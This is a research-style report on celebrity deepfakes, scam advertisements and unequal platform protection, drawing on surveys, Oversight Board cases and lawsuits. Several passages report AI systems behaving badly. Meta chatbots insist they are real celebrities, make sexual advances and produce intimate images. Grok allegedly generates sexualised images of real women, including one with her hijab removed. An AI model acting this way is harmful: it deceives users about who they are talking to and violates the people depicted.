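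Meta announced the system in October 2024. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for accepting the Ronaldo advertisement despite having such technology, but the video dates from September, so the system may not have been running when Meta accepted the advertisement. The missed reports and the rule that stopped ordinary reviewers from acting are better grounds for criticism.

The system can protect only people whose pictures are in it, so the choice of whom to enrol matters more than how accurately it matches faces. The BBC's brief account of the announcement doesn't cover whom Meta planned to enrol. A company that starts with the people who complain most, or whose faces appear in the most reported advertisements, will include Lewis and Ronaldo long before a regional newsreader whom a few hundred thousand people trust. Singapore has taken part of the decision away from Meta by requiring some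 use of facial recognition to combat the impersonation of public figures, and it told Reuters in late 2025 that it would extend its rules.

### Celebrity chatbots on Meta's own services

In August 2025 Reuters found dozens of chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp that posed as celebrities, including Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* reports that users had built many of them with a Meta tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, including two of Swift. During several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted that they were the real people, made sexual advances and invited the tester to meet. When asked for intimate pictures, the chatbots of adult celebrities produced realistic images of them in lingerie or in the bath.

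Stone said Meta's tools should not have made the intimate pictures and blamed the company's poor enforcement of its rules. Meta allowed celebrity characters if they were labeled "parody", though Reuters found some that weren't. Meta deleted about a dozen of the characters shortly before Reuters published its report. Stone described the employee's chatbots as product testing, but users had interacted with her chatbots more than 10 million times. That total includes chatbots she made that were not based on celebrities.

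Like the false Pitt, these chatbots held flirtatious conversations under a famous name, but they did so automatically. They were not scams, since nobody asked users for money. A "parody" label at the top does little if the chatbot then insists that it is Swift. Some fans already become obsessed with stars, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who heads the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, worried that a chatbot claiming to be the celebrity could encourage them and put the star at risk. Whether such imitations infringe a star's right of publicity is a separate legal question.

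### Mostly men's faces in investment scams

Women make up the great majority of people in sexual deepfakes, but the evidence suggests that scams use men more often, at least in British investment fraud. Greeves published a list of the 20 public figures mentioned most often in reports to Action Fraud in 2022 and 2023, and 17 of them were men. Lewis had 1,151 mentions, Swift 771 and Musk 492, and nobody else reached 100.

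Swift's high position probably reflects her concerts. Greeves links touring musicians mainly to ticket scams, in which a criminal can use Swift's name without imitating her. Without the four singers Greeves gives as examples (Swift, Adele, Ed Sheeran and Lewis Capaldi), men account for 96% of the mentions in the top 20. The share is still 92% if Martin Lewis is also excluded. His website compiled the list by asking its followers which celebrities they had seen. The Action Fraud reports cover all kinds of scams, whether or not they use AI.

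Later investigations focused on deepfakes found the same pattern. Cavaglieri names Lewis, Starmer, Morgan, Musk, Farage and Richard Branson as scammers' favourite faces. Which?'s *Investment scams surge* adds Rishi Sunak and the adventurer Bear Grylls. Scammers selling investments want people associated with money or power, and most famous business figures and politicians are men. The imbalance may therefore reflect who holds such positions more than any preference for men among scammers.

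By contrast, IBTimes UK's *Celebrity Deepfake Scams Explode as AI Passes 8M Files* reports that Swift, Johansson, Jenna Ortega and Sydney Sweeney led the security software company McAfee's 2025 ranking of celebrities whose likenesses scammers use. The lists may differ because McAfee's customers and Action Fraud's complainants meet different scams. A ranking that included false giveaways and beauty products would contain more actresses than one dominated by bitcoin scams. It therefore isn't clear whether scammers use men's or women's likenesses more often in fraud as a whole.

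Romance scammers pose as someone the victim might fall in love with. Most of the widely reported celebrity cases involve women deceived by someone posing as an actor. IBTimes UK describes another, in which a fan of the soap opera actor Steve Burton sent more than $80,000 after receiving synthetic videos and cloned voice messages. In Britain, however, men file more reports of romance fraud than women do. Most of those men were presumably deceived by scammers posing as women, but the figures don't show how many of those scammers claimed to be famous.

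### The person who pays and the person impersonated

When Healey met the real Martin Lewis in a BBC studio, Lewis told him it was difficult to sit in the same room, knowing that Healey had paid because he trusted Lewis. "These criminals, thieves, organised crime people have perverted my reputation," Lewis said. Lewis takes no advertising work. He had already sued Facebook over scam advertisements that used his face, and had campaigned for years to bring such advertisements under the Online Safety Act. By his own account, his face is still used in British scams more than anyone else's.

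British banks must now reimburse many people whom criminals trick into making a transfer, and UK Finance reports that they returned 88% of the losses covered by the rules in the first year. Karen's £2,000 wasn't covered because she had first sent it to a cryptocurrency account in her own name, and her bank repaid her only after Which? intervened. Healey made his payments before the rules took effect. Two of his lenders cancelled their loans after he went to the police, but when he met Lewis he still owed the other two £20,000 and almost £6,000 in interest.

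## How visibility changes the harm

A sexual deepfake can do harm even if nobody believes it, so a celebrity's ability to deny it protects her only partly. Fame reduces some harms and increases others, so we have to consider them separately before asking whether a celebrity is better or worse off than a private person.

### Five kinds of harm

A sexual deepfake violates a person's sexual autonomy, which includes deciding whether and how other people see her in a sexual scene. On some accounts, the violation occurs as soon as someone makes the deepfake, even if she never learns it exists.

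A victim's fear and distress begin when she finds out about the deepfakes. The streamer QTCinderella found out in 2023, after another streamer, Brandon Ewing, accidentally showed his browser tabs during a broadcast. Vice's *'You Feel So Violated'* reports that the tabs revealed a site selling deepfakes of female streamers, and that screenshots then spread the site's name, some of the images and the names of more than a dozen women. According to USA Today's *She discovered a naked video of herself online, but it wasn't her* (2023), explicit screenshots flooded QTCinderella's inbox. She recognised her face but not her body, and for a second she wondered whether the footage was real.

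Deepfakes can also appear when people search for someone's name, because a search engine can list a page that contains the name even if the pictures on it are fake. The disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz learned about deepfakes of herself from a Google Alert, which emails people when a chosen phrase appears online. An employer, a new partner or a child could find the same pages years later.

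Lost work is the hardest of the harms to document. *Celebrity status, sex, and variation in psychopathy predicts judgements* (Fido, Rao and Harper, 2022) cites earlier evidence that employers have dismissed people whose real intimate images leaked, because they feared for the organisation's reputation. An employer might do the same over a picture it knows is fake, to avoid complaints. For celebrities, there is little evidence beyond the comments of the publicist who doubted in 1998 that anyone had lost a role. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn et al., 2025) describes a general lack of research on how sexual deepfakes affect victims.

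Some women respond by withdrawing from public life. They post less, avoid certain subjects, or decide not to run for office. Unlike the other harms, this one can affect women who haven't been targeted themselves, because they see what happened to someone else. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a representative survey of 1,403 British adults in which women were significantly more likely than men to fear becoming a target of deepfake pornography. However, the survey measured fear, which doesn't always lead people to withdraw.

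### Why it matters even if nobody is fooled

Some of these harms don't depend on anyone believing the deepfake is real. A woman who sees a colleague humiliated by a deepfake has a reason to keep quiet even if everyone knows the picture is fake. It is harder to explain what is wrong with a deepfake that has no effects at all. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, offers an explanation that would apply to every sexual deepfake.

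Kirkpatrick, a philosopher at Oxford, starts from a thought experiment by Carl Öhman. A man uses a woman's public photographs to make a pornographic deepfake for himself. The technology guarantees that she will never find out and that nobody else can ever see the video, so she suffers no distress and no damage to her reputation or job. If deepfakes are wrong only because they harm people, the man has done nothing wrong. Kirkpatrick expects most readers to reject that conclusion.

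Kirkpatrick compares the man to a trespasser who walks through someone's property and damages nothing. The trespasser still wrongs the owner, because the owner has the right to decide who comes in. Philosophers call this a bare wronging, meaning a wrong that harms none of the victim's interests except her interest in making that decision. Kirkpatrick argues that people have similar authority over their face and voice. They have an interest in being the only source of the actions presented as theirs, and someone who makes a deepfake of them without permission violates that interest.

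His next example also removes deception. Someone hires a body double to re-enact, frame by frame, a scene that a pornographic actor has already published, then adds the actor's face. Viewers learn nothing false or private about what the actor has done, but Kirkpatrick thinks the actor is still wronged. If you owe a man £50 and he steals your chequebook and forges a cheque to himself for exactly that amount, he has taken only what you owe, but he had no authority to sign. Telling the bank about the forgery wouldn't make it permissible, and by the same reasoning a disclaimer on a deepfake doesn't give its maker permission.

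Kirkpatrick argues that making a picture public does not give others permission to use it for anything they like. He is responding to the view, which people sometimes hold, that a star who has published thousands of photographs, and perhaps acted in nude scenes, has little left to violate. He calls the distress, damaged reputation and other harms "secondary wrongs". On his account, these can be very serious, but the first wrong is the same whether or not the person is famous.

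Not everyone shares the intuition about the secret video. Story and Jenkins, two philosophers whom Kirkpatrick discusses, conclude that making a deepfake and keeping it to oneself isn't obviously wrong in itself. Kirkpatrick admits that he has no argument to settle the matter and writes for readers who already share the intuition. Story and Jenkins do think that distributing such videos is wrong, so the disagreement matters much less for images that circulate online.

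His line between acceptable and unacceptable pictures is a bigger problem. He allows a hobbyist to paint a realistic portrait of a celebrity from a photograph because the painter's skill produces the picture, whereas an AI system uses the celebrity's facial data as raw material. Yet an actress could object to a photorealistic nude painting of herself being displayed in public for nearly the same reasons she could object to a deepfake. It is also unclear whether the composites that people made by hand in the 1990s count as the maker's own work. If they do, the theory permits them, which seems wrong.

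Authority over one's face also doesn't explain why some deepfakes are so much worse than others. An unauthorised clip of a singer baking a cake takes the same decision away from her as a pornographic one. Öhman's explanation is that deepfake pornography belongs to a wider system that degrades women. Kirkpatrick accepts that this helps explain how severe the wrong is, but adds that a rich, white, heterosexual man would also be wronged by a secret pornographic deepfake. Both points seem right. The act is wrong because the person didn't permit it, but how wrong it is depends largely on its effects and social setting.

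### What targeted celebrities describe

Twomey, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *What do you expect?*, analysed public statements by nine celebrities, eight women and one non-binary person, who had been targeted with sexual deepfakes. The paper calls these celebrities "usees", meaning people whom a technology targets directly, without their consent and often without their knowledge. The nine describe the harm of being targeted and the distress of learning that the videos exist.

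They also describe other people blaming them or trying to silence them. The full title, "What do you expect? You're part of the internet", fairly summarizes the message that people with an audience should expect sexual abuse. University College Cork's *Deepfakes/Real Harms Toolkit*, from the same research project, adds that celebrities often feel the people who make the images think they deserve it as "public figures". They report that the images lead to more harassment, and raise the possibility of stalking and death threats.

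This kind of blame insults victims and also makes redress harder to get. A woman who complains risks having more people tell her she should have expected it, and possibly look for the video. Twomey and colleagues name the industry behind the abuse as another obstacle. With many makers, sellers and websites involved, one successful complaint may change very little.

The study used critical discursive psychology, which examines how people describe an experience and what their descriptions accomplish, such as answering an accusation before anyone makes it. This method suits the question of what celebrities have to argue against, but the study can't show how common or severe the distress is, because all nine people had chosen to speak publicly. Someone who wasn't bothered by the images would have had little reason to make a statement, and someone who was too distressed might have avoided making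 one. The journal version, *What do you expect?* (2026), calls the nine "western celebrities" in its title, so the findings may not hold for a Korean singer or an Indian journalist.

### How other people judge the harm

Fido, Rao and Harper ran two experiments that show how much the public shares the attitude these celebrities complain about. British adults recruited online read short stories about sexual deepfakes, then rated on seven-point scales how much the victim was to blame, how criminal the behaviour was and how much it would harm the victim.

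In the first experiment, 290 people each read one version of a story in which Taylor, who is attracted to Ashley, makes fake pornographic videos of Ashley and shares them with friends. Ashley was either a barista at the local coffee shop or a famous actor and singer, and either a man or a woman. The average harm rating was 5.72, and participants rated the harm to the celebrity 0.49 points lower than the harm to the barista. The gap between male and female victims was nearly the same (0.51).

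The difference came almost entirely from men. Men rated the harm to the celebrity 0.82 points lower, while women rated it only 0.15 lower, which could easily be chance. Men also judged the deepfake of a celebrity to be less criminal, by 0.55 points, and women made no such distinction. Participants blamed victims very little, about 1.6 out of 7 on average, and fame had no overall effect on blame.

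In the second experiment, 364 different people each read six stories. The victim was a real film star, a close friend or a stranger found on social media, and the maker either kept the video private or shared it. The ratings below average the published results for participants attracted to men and participants attracted to women, two groups of equal size.

| Victim and use | Harm | Criminality | Blame |
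|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity, kept private | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| Celebrity, shared | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| Friend, kept private | 5.4 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Friend, shared | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Stranger, kept private | 5.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Stranger, shared | 6.0 | 5.4 | 1.7 |

Participants thought a celebrity would suffer less from a video that the maker shared than a stranger would from one that nobody else saw. Overall, they rated the harm about a point lower for the celebrity than for the friend or the stranger. Fame had a much smaller effect on how criminal they rated the act, between 0.3 and 0.4 points, while sharing the video added about a point. This time, fame's effect on harm ratings did not differ significantly between participants attracted to women and those attracted to men, so it seems unlikely that only men thought celebrities would suffer less.

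Fido and colleagues do not know why people answered this way. They suggest that participants may see abuse as part of being famous, or think celebrities bring it on themselves. The blame ratings count against the second suggestion, because participants blamed the celebrity no more than the friend and very slightly less than the stranger. People seem to think celebrities are not to blame but are hurt less than other victims.

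Some of that may be reasonable. One question was whether Taylor's actions would create fear in the victim, and a singer who will never meet Taylor has less reason to be afraid than the barista, who works in a shop Taylor can visit every day. The second experiment is harder to interpret because the stories differed in more than fame. Deepfaking a friend of nearly ten years is also a betrayal, and participants may have had their own opinions of Mila Kunis, the star in the version for people attracted to women.

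The effect may also not extend to other forms of abuse. Fido, Rushton and colleagues (2024), in *Judgement Differences of Types of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, studied judgements of sharing private images without consent and sending unwanted ones. Contrary to their expectations, the victim's celebrity status made no further difference among 207 participants. Either people are more lenient about celebrities only when the image is fake, or the sample was too small to detect the effect.

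A much larger survey found that the target's fame made almost no difference to whether people thought sexual deepfakes should be a crime. This was the ten-country survey from mid-2023 in which 2.2% of adults reported being victims. Its 16,693 respondents rated whether various acts should be crimes on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated paying for a sexual deepfake of a celebrity only 0.03 points lower than paying for one of an ordinary person, and the gap for viewing was the same. Women rated viewing a deepfake of a celebrity 0.58 points higher than men did, a gap almost 20 times as large as the one between celebrities and ordinary people.

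These results are more consistent than they first appear. In the experiments, too, fame affected perceived harm much more than perceived criminality, so many people may believe that a star suffers less and still want the law to protect her. Only about 4% of the 1,296 usable survey comments blamed victims, though the two people who sorted them often disagreed. Both projects predate the Swift and Grok cases, and attitudes may have changed since. Only 28% of survey respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography.

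Respondents' viewing depended more on whether the person depicted was a celebrity than their opinions about the law did. About 6.2% said they had viewed deepfake pornography of celebrities, compared with 2.9% for ordinary people. Celebrity videos are easier to find, which could explain most of the gap.

A minority of people regard public figures as acceptable targets, and this belief may matter more than the average opinion. University College Cork's *World-first tool reduces harmful engagement with AI-generated explicit images* (2026) reports that people are more likely to engage with such images if they believe certain myths about deepfakes, including that public figures are legitimate targets and that a fake does harm only if viewers think it is real. *The Development and Validation of the Deepfake Myth Acceptance Scale (DMAS)* describes a six-item questionnaire that measures belief in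 such myths and argues that these beliefs encourage people to watch, make and share deepfake videos.

The causation could also run the other way, since a man who already watches such videos has a motive to believe they are harmless. The Cork researchers examined this in tests with more than 2,000 people, using a ten-minute online lesson that challenges the myths. The lesson reduced people's belief in the myths and their stated intention to engage with harmful deepfakes, and the researchers still found effects weeks later. This is some evidence that the beliefs contribute to the behaviour, although people who say they will stop watching don't always stop.

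### Does fame protect the target?

There are good reasons to think that fame lessens the harm. A film star can deny that a video is real in front of millions of people, and most of them will believe her, because a genuine sex tape would be major news. She can also pay lawyers, and her publicist knows whom to call at a platform. A teacher has none of these advantages, and may have to persuade her head teacher, her pupils' parents and her own family one at a time that the video is fake.

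An interview in *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) shows that deepfakes can hurt a private person with very little publicity. A woman and her boyfriend had used an app to make videos of themselves kissing and hugging. After they broke up and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband. She was terrified that this would lead to a divorce, and she couldn't simply disown the videos because she had helped make them. Her husband, whose opinion mattered most, is the only viewer she mentions.

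The argument about belief is largely right for the biggest stars but less convincing for people known only within a small community. QTCinderella was briefly unsure whether the footage of her own body was real, so a follower who saw only a screenshot might well have been fooled.

Even a successful denial makes more people aware of the video, and the target has to speak about it. Vice reports that giving interviews about her harassment was the last thing QTCinderella wanted to do. Denial also can't undo the violation that Kirkpatrick describes, and it may not stop threats like those Rana Ayyub received.

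Suing is of limited use because the images spread beyond the first poster. Jankowicz pursued a copyright claim against the original poster of her videos and says they kept spreading. The nine celebrities in the study by Twomey and colleagues also described obstacles to getting help, despite having more public standing than most victims.

Celebrities can also draw on support from one another and from fans, an advantage the usual argument leaves out. Twomey, in *Designing Responsibly To Stop Deepfake Abuse Perpetration*, notes that targeted celebrities have organised their responses and supported one another in group chats, and that fans of Korean pop groups have protected their idols, as Swift's fans did.

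But fame also brings far more people who make and watch deepfakes. The ten most targeted celebrities on the 4chan board appeared in about 170 items each in six weeks, and each new image can start the process again. A larger audience also makes it more likely that at least one viewer will turn up at the celebrity's house. If one viewer in a million became a stalker, to use an invented rate, a video with 14,000 views would very probably produce none, while one with 47 million would produce about 47. At any fixed rate, a larger audience would be expected to produce more stalkers.

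Fame therefore makes people less likely to believe the image and makes some copies easier to get taken down. But it does not reduce the violation, and it increases the number of hostile strangers. There is not yet enough research on victims to say whether stars suffer less overall. The experiments by Fido and colleagues don't answer that, because they measured what observers imagine. Moderately well-known people, such as streamers, local politicians and reporters, may be in the weakest position, because they are visible enough to attract strangers but often have no publicist, legal team or crowd of fans.

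### Women in Congress

In late 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that Jankowicz founded to research disinformation, counted how many members of the US Congress appeared on deepfake sites. According to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, the researchers built a search engine that looked for the members' full names, abbreviations and nicknames on 11 well-known sites. They found more than 35,000 mentions of sexual images depicting 26 members. Twenty-five were women, nearly 16% of the women in Congress.

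The count in Congress shows that sexual deepfakes are more than a minor problem in politics, even though politicians were only 2.2% of the people Han and colleagues investigated on MrDeepFakes. There are far fewer congresswomen than actresses, so congresswomen can make up a tiny share of the images while each one faces a high risk.

The think tank calculated that women were 70 times more likely than men to be targets. The imbalance is beyond doubt, but the exact ratio is uncertain because it depends on a single man. If the researchers had found a second, it would have fallen to about 35. Younger members were more likely to be targets, while party and region made no difference. Several pages can mention the same video, so the 35,000 mentions don't equal 35,000 separate deepfakes. The count of 26 members is probably too low, because a search of 11 sites misses private chats and any video whose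 title doesn't name the person.

The researchers told the office of every affected member of Congress what they had found. Soon afterwards, the sites removed all or almost all of the images of most of these members. The researchers could not explain the removals and said the timing might be a coincidence. They still saw the speed as a sign of privilege, because an ordinary woman who asked for removal would be very unlikely to get such a quick response. But even for members of Congress, removal did not always clear the search results, because Google sometimes continued to list the pages after the content had gone.

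None of this shows that deepfakes have driven anyone out of Congress, and the count was not designed to measure that. Jankowicz argues that women everywhere learn from the images what may happen if they speak up. The closest evidence in The Markup's article involves real footage. Susanna Gibson, a Democrat in Virginia, narrowly lost a legislative race after a Republican operative gave The Washington Post recordings of sexual livestreams featuring her and her husband. In the following months, Gibson said, young women told her they felt discouraged from running because someone might use intimate images against them. A deepfake could deter a candidate in the same way, even if she had never recorded anything. The number of women who have decided not to run for this reason is unknown.

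### Journalists and activists

The most widely quoted figures on withdrawal come from *Tipping Point*, a report by Posetti, Williams and colleagues (2026) for UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality. They surveyed more than 640 women in public-facing roles, including journalists, activists and human rights defenders, in 119 countries in late 2025. Davies gives the main results in *'Virtual rape'*, a Euronews article. The last column below converts her percentages into approximate numbers of women, assuming each percentage covers all 640.

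| What the women reported | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted sexual advances or intimate images | 27% | 173 |
| Personal images shared without consent | 12% | 77 |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images of them | 6% | 38 |
| Self-censorship on social media | 41% | 262 |
| Self-censorship at work | 19% | 122 |
| Anxiety or depression | 25% | 160 |
| Diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder | 13% | 83 |

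Most of the women who censored themselves on social media had not reported a deepfake of themselves, although news stories often present the 41% as an effect of AI. Davies's article, for example, opens with the claim that AI-powered abuse is pushing women out of public life. About 262 women censored themselves on social media, but only about 38 had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images. Even if all 38 censored themselves, they would make up about 15% of the total. For self-censorship at work, targets could make up no more than about 31%.

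Other online abuse is far more common. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Women Survey Report Reveals Rising Violence Against Women Journalists* describes an earlier report from the same survey, published in December 2025, which found that nearly 70% of the women had experienced online violence in the course of their work. A journalist may stop posting because of daily insults and threats, even if she has never seen a fake picture of herself.

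The 6% could understate the influence of deepfakes. Some women won't know a fake of them exists, and others may keep their photographs or opinions offline because they fear one. Comparing women who had been deepfaked with women who had suffered other abuse would be more informative, but 38 people are too few for a precise answer. Even with a random sample of that size, the estimated share who censor themselves could be off by 16 percentage points in either direction.

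The sample was not random. *Tipping Point* (2026) says UN Women distributed the questionnaire in five languages with UNESCO and the International Center for Journalists. Women who had suffered abuse had more reason to fill it in, which would make the percentages too high. But those who had already left journalism because of abuse were less likely to receive it, so the survey may have missed some of the most serious cases of withdrawal. It averaged only five or six respondents per country, too few to compare countries. Accounts also differ on the total number of respondents. An Associated Press story in Newsday on the December report puts it at more than 6,900, about ten times the number given elsewhere.

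Journalists reported more self-censorship than the group as a whole. UN Women says that nearly half of them held back on social media and 22% in their work. These percentages describe the women who answered and may not hold for women in public life generally. The 41% figure also appears in The Markup's article about Congress, but there it refers to American research on women aged 18 to 29 who censor themselves to avoid online harassment. The match is a coincidence, and neither figure isolates the effect of deepfakes.

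The rate at which women journalists report online violence to the police has doubled since 2020, according to UN Women's *Reports to police of online violence against women journalists double since 2020* (2026), though this could reflect either more abuse or more willingness to report it. About a quarter of the respondents who went to the police felt that officers blamed them, with questions such as "What did you do to provoke the violence?" The same proportion said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves from further harm.

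## Who gets protection: money, status, race and nationality

In July 2024 Meta's Oversight Board decided two cases about fake nude pictures of famous women, one American and one Indian. Meta had removed the American woman's picture automatically but left the Indian woman's on Instagram until the Board took up the case, even though a user had reported it and appealed. Both women were public figures covered by the same rules, so fame alone can't explain the difference.

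### An American and an Indian public figure

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) gives the history of each picture without naming the women.

| | American public figure | Indian public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appeared | A Facebook group for AI creations | An Instagram account for AI pictures of Indian women |
| What it showed | A nude woman being groped, with the celebrity's name in the caption | A nude woman from behind, with her face visible |
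| Meta's first response | Removed the post automatically | Closed a user's report after 48 hours without reviewing it |
| Who appealed to Meta | The person who posted it | The person who reported it |
| Result of that appeal | Closed automatically | Closed automatically |
| When Meta banked the picture | Before this post appeared | After the Board asked why it hadn't |

Meta keeps banks of pictures that its reviewers have found to break a rule. It stores each one as a hash, a compact digital fingerprint, and removes matching uploads without waiting for a report. Meta's specialists had reviewed and banked the picture of the American woman after someone posted it earlier, so Meta's system removed the copy that another user posted.

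News coverage mattered because Meta's staff generally have to approve a picture before it enters a bank. Meta told the Oversight Board that media reports had shown the American woman's picture was spreading, so it had added the picture to a bank. It had seen no such reports about the Indian woman. She depended on an Instagram user who was worried about teenagers seeing explicit pictures of celebrities and kept appealing.

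Meta reviewed neither appeal. The person who had posted the American woman's picture appealed, and it stayed down, while the appeal over the Indian woman's picture came from someone who wanted it removed, so it stayed up.

Two posts are too few to show that Meta generally treats Indian women worse than American women. The American picture also broke a second rule, against showing someone squeezing a woman's breast, and an American actress whose fakes never reached the news might have waited just as long. Nationality probably matters indirectly, because Meta, a Californian company, is more likely to notice a story in the American press than one in a Marathi newspaper.

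Organisations that help Indian women described other obstacles to the Board. The RATI Foundation, which helps victims get AI-made sexual images taken off Meta's platforms, had never heard of the rule that Meta applied to both pictures. Meta called it a ban on "derogatory sexualized photoshop" and listed it under bullying, so RATI had been reporting such images as nudity or sexual exploitation. Another group, Breakthrough Trust, said that Indian police and courts often ask women why they put pictures of themselves online, even when the images are deepfakes.

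### A private woman on Instagram

In 2026 the Oversight Board decided a similar case, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, about a woman with no public profile. An Instagram user had posted an eight-second clip in September 2025 that shows her adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. A friend of hers said the clip was AI-made, that she had not consented to it, and that the same user kept making sexual content from her image. She had already closed her account.

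Meta's software flagged the clip the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but nobody reviewed it. Two users then reported it, and the friend appealed, but still nobody reviewed it. When the Board asked about the clip, Meta's specialists reviewed it and decided to leave it up for adults only. They said they had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the clip herself. Meta acknowledged that it would have removed the clip if she had.

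Meta says it applies the same test to public figures and everyone else. It looks for a sign that the person did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a report from the person depicted, or confirmation from the police, the press or a victim's representative. But reporters seldom write about fakes of private people, and the Oversight Board concluded that their only practical option is to report the picture themselves. The Board ordered Meta to remove the clip.

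Meta has some reason to be cautious, because if it accepted anyone's word that a stranger had not consented, people could use false reports to remove pictures that adults had posted willingly. The Board's compromise is to let users name in advance trusted friends or relatives who could report on their behalf. This would not have helped the woman in the clip unless she had named someone before she closed her account. Some Board members would also accept reports from any user who recognises someone who has no account. That would have covered her, but it would be easier to abuse.

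Access to help also depended on where people lived. Meta had a special form for reporting intimate images, with a separate option for deepfakes, but at the time of the decision only residents of Texas and Florida could use it. The Board lists the case under Colombia, Mexico and Peru, whose residents could not use the form even if they were famous.

### From a global star to a private person

Taylor Swift's fans buried the fakes, a platform blocked searches for her name, and the White House publicly supported her. Stars can also buy legal protection in advance. According to the ABA Journal, Matthew McConaughey's lawyers have registered trademarks to protect his voice and likeness from AI, including a recording of his best-known film line. Swift owns a large portfolio of trademarks, which one trademark lawyer expects to strengthen her position against AI imitations. Another lawyer, whose firm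 has represented Kendrick Lamar, says the removal demands he has sent have worked.

These accounts come from lawyers who sell the services they describe, so they are good evidence of what a star can buy but weaker evidence of how well it works. A trademark is mainly useful against someone who uses a name or voice to make money, such as the maker of a fake advertisement, and would probably do little against an anonymous 4chan user.

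Politicians have a public platform, but using it can attract more abuse. On 6 January 2026 the British MP Jess Asato posted that using AI to strip women without their consent was sexual assault. About five days later, X users began asking Grok for sexualized images of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports that one was a video made from a television interview. Asato has sued xAI in London for misusing her private information and breaking data protection law. The timing suggests that users were punishing her for the post, although some might have targeted her anyway.

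Personal connections don't guarantee help either. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer who has a child with Elon Musk, reported deepfakes of herself to X. X first replied that they did not violate its policies, according to Newsday. It later promised not to let anyone use or alter images of her without her consent. She sued xAI in January. Fortune (2026) reports that xAI countersued and that the two sides fought over moving the case to Texas. Few targets could have afforded even that dispute.

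People with moderate fame may get no response from a platform without going to court. Faith Jenkins Lattimore, who presented a courtroom television show, and her husband, the singer Kenny Lattimore, found as many as 35 videos about themselves on YouTube in 30 days in 2025. The videos were not sexual deepfakes but mostly gossip about their marriage and his sexuality, and the couple say an AI-made voice narrated them. Although she is a former corporate lawyer, they could not get YouTube to act by telling it that the stories were false. They then sued the man who ran the channel.

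Less is known about regional broadcasters. The Guatemalan newscasters on MrDeepFakes are well documented as targets, but the study that found them did not follow what happened to them. Their employers presumably had lawyers, and the newscasters could have denied the videos on air, but a foreign website might have ignored both.

How well small influencers are protected also mostly has to be inferred. Fontana and colleagues found many content creators among the people targeted through Grok, but did not track complaints. Someone with 20,000 followers has many photographs online and an audience of strangers, but is unlikely to have a contact at the platform or get national press coverage. If she closes her account, as the woman in the Instagram clip did, she also loses the income it brings.

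The evidence on private people comes largely from lawsuits, so it consists of allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* describes an anonymous woman who posted a fully clothed photograph of herself and found the next day that Grok had published a version showing her in a bikini. She said the image stayed up for three days, and that she missed work trying to get it removed and worried that her colleagues would see it. KQED reports on others who complained to X, including a woman in Ohio who found at least six altered images in two days and a man in New Jersey who found two.

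A class action lets many such people share one set of lawyers, and plaintiffs who sue anonymously avoid further publicity. But since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas. Suing far from home is harder for someone who is already missing work than for someone with a large law firm.

### Sex workers

Deepfakes affect sex workers both when makers put celebrities' faces on porn performers' bodies and when they make deepfakes of the performers themselves. The counts from Grok and Civitai include performers targeted by name, but Han and colleagues did not study the performers whose bodies appear in face swaps. There are presumably many, since every pornographic face swap uses somebody's footage.

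Under Meta's rules, a performer can lose protection because of her job. The policy on intimate images that the Oversight Board examined in 2024 covered only pictures that were "non-commercial or produced in a private setting". The version in the 2026 decision replaces "or" with "and". If Meta applies that wording literally, the policy is narrower and would exclude a scene that a performer filmed for sale. If someone has covered her face with an actress's, a reviewer also can't match her to the picture when she reports it.

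Meta would probably still remove the video, because it bans most nudity regardless of consent and its rule against sexualised fakes protects the actress. Neither rule depends on whether the performer consented. In 2024 the Board recommended dropping the non-commercial condition for manipulated sexual images. That change could have helped performers, although the case was about two celebrities.

Newer tools make it harder for a performer to identify her part in the image. An image generator trained partly on pornography produces a body that isn't any one person's, and footage of thousands of performers may have contributed to it.

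People may well take sex workers' complaints less seriously. Targeted celebrities hear that they should expect abuse because they are public figures, and a woman who sells sexual pictures is likely to hear this more often. Kirkpatrick's argument about the body double answers this well, since someone who agreed to film one scene has not agreed to another. The experiments by Fido and colleagues never included a sex worker, so they can't show how much less sympathy she would receive.

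### The hijab in Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in a federal court in California on 18 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarises her 47-page complaint, whose allegations are unproven.

Al-Khatahtbeh posted a photograph of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several accounts replied with requests to Grok, which published images of her in bikinis and lingerie, and one without her hijab and original outfit. Other images had a racial slur and another insult written on her forehead. She argues that removing the hijab was part of the sexual abuse and deliberately targeted her religion.

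If she is right, a filter that checks only for nudity or swimwear would miss part of what happened. Most such filters would allow a picture of her fully clothed but with her hair uncovered, and X's January rule against putting real people in revealing clothing would not clearly cover it. Bot Mutiny also cites Guardian tests in which ChatGPT and Gemini, as well as Grok, removed a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman.

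Experts told the Oversight Board that many platforms define sexual harm by Western standards, focusing on nudity and sexual acts. In some conservative communities, they said, a fake of a fully clothed woman with men can lead to forced marriage or violence. The Board's 2024 decision mentions an 18-year-old in Pakistan whose father and uncle reportedly shot her dead after an altered photograph of her with a man spread online. A platform could treat the removal of religious clothing from a real person's image as a sexualised edit when the person objects. Banning every fake that might offend some community would go too far, since it would also remove much harmless satire.

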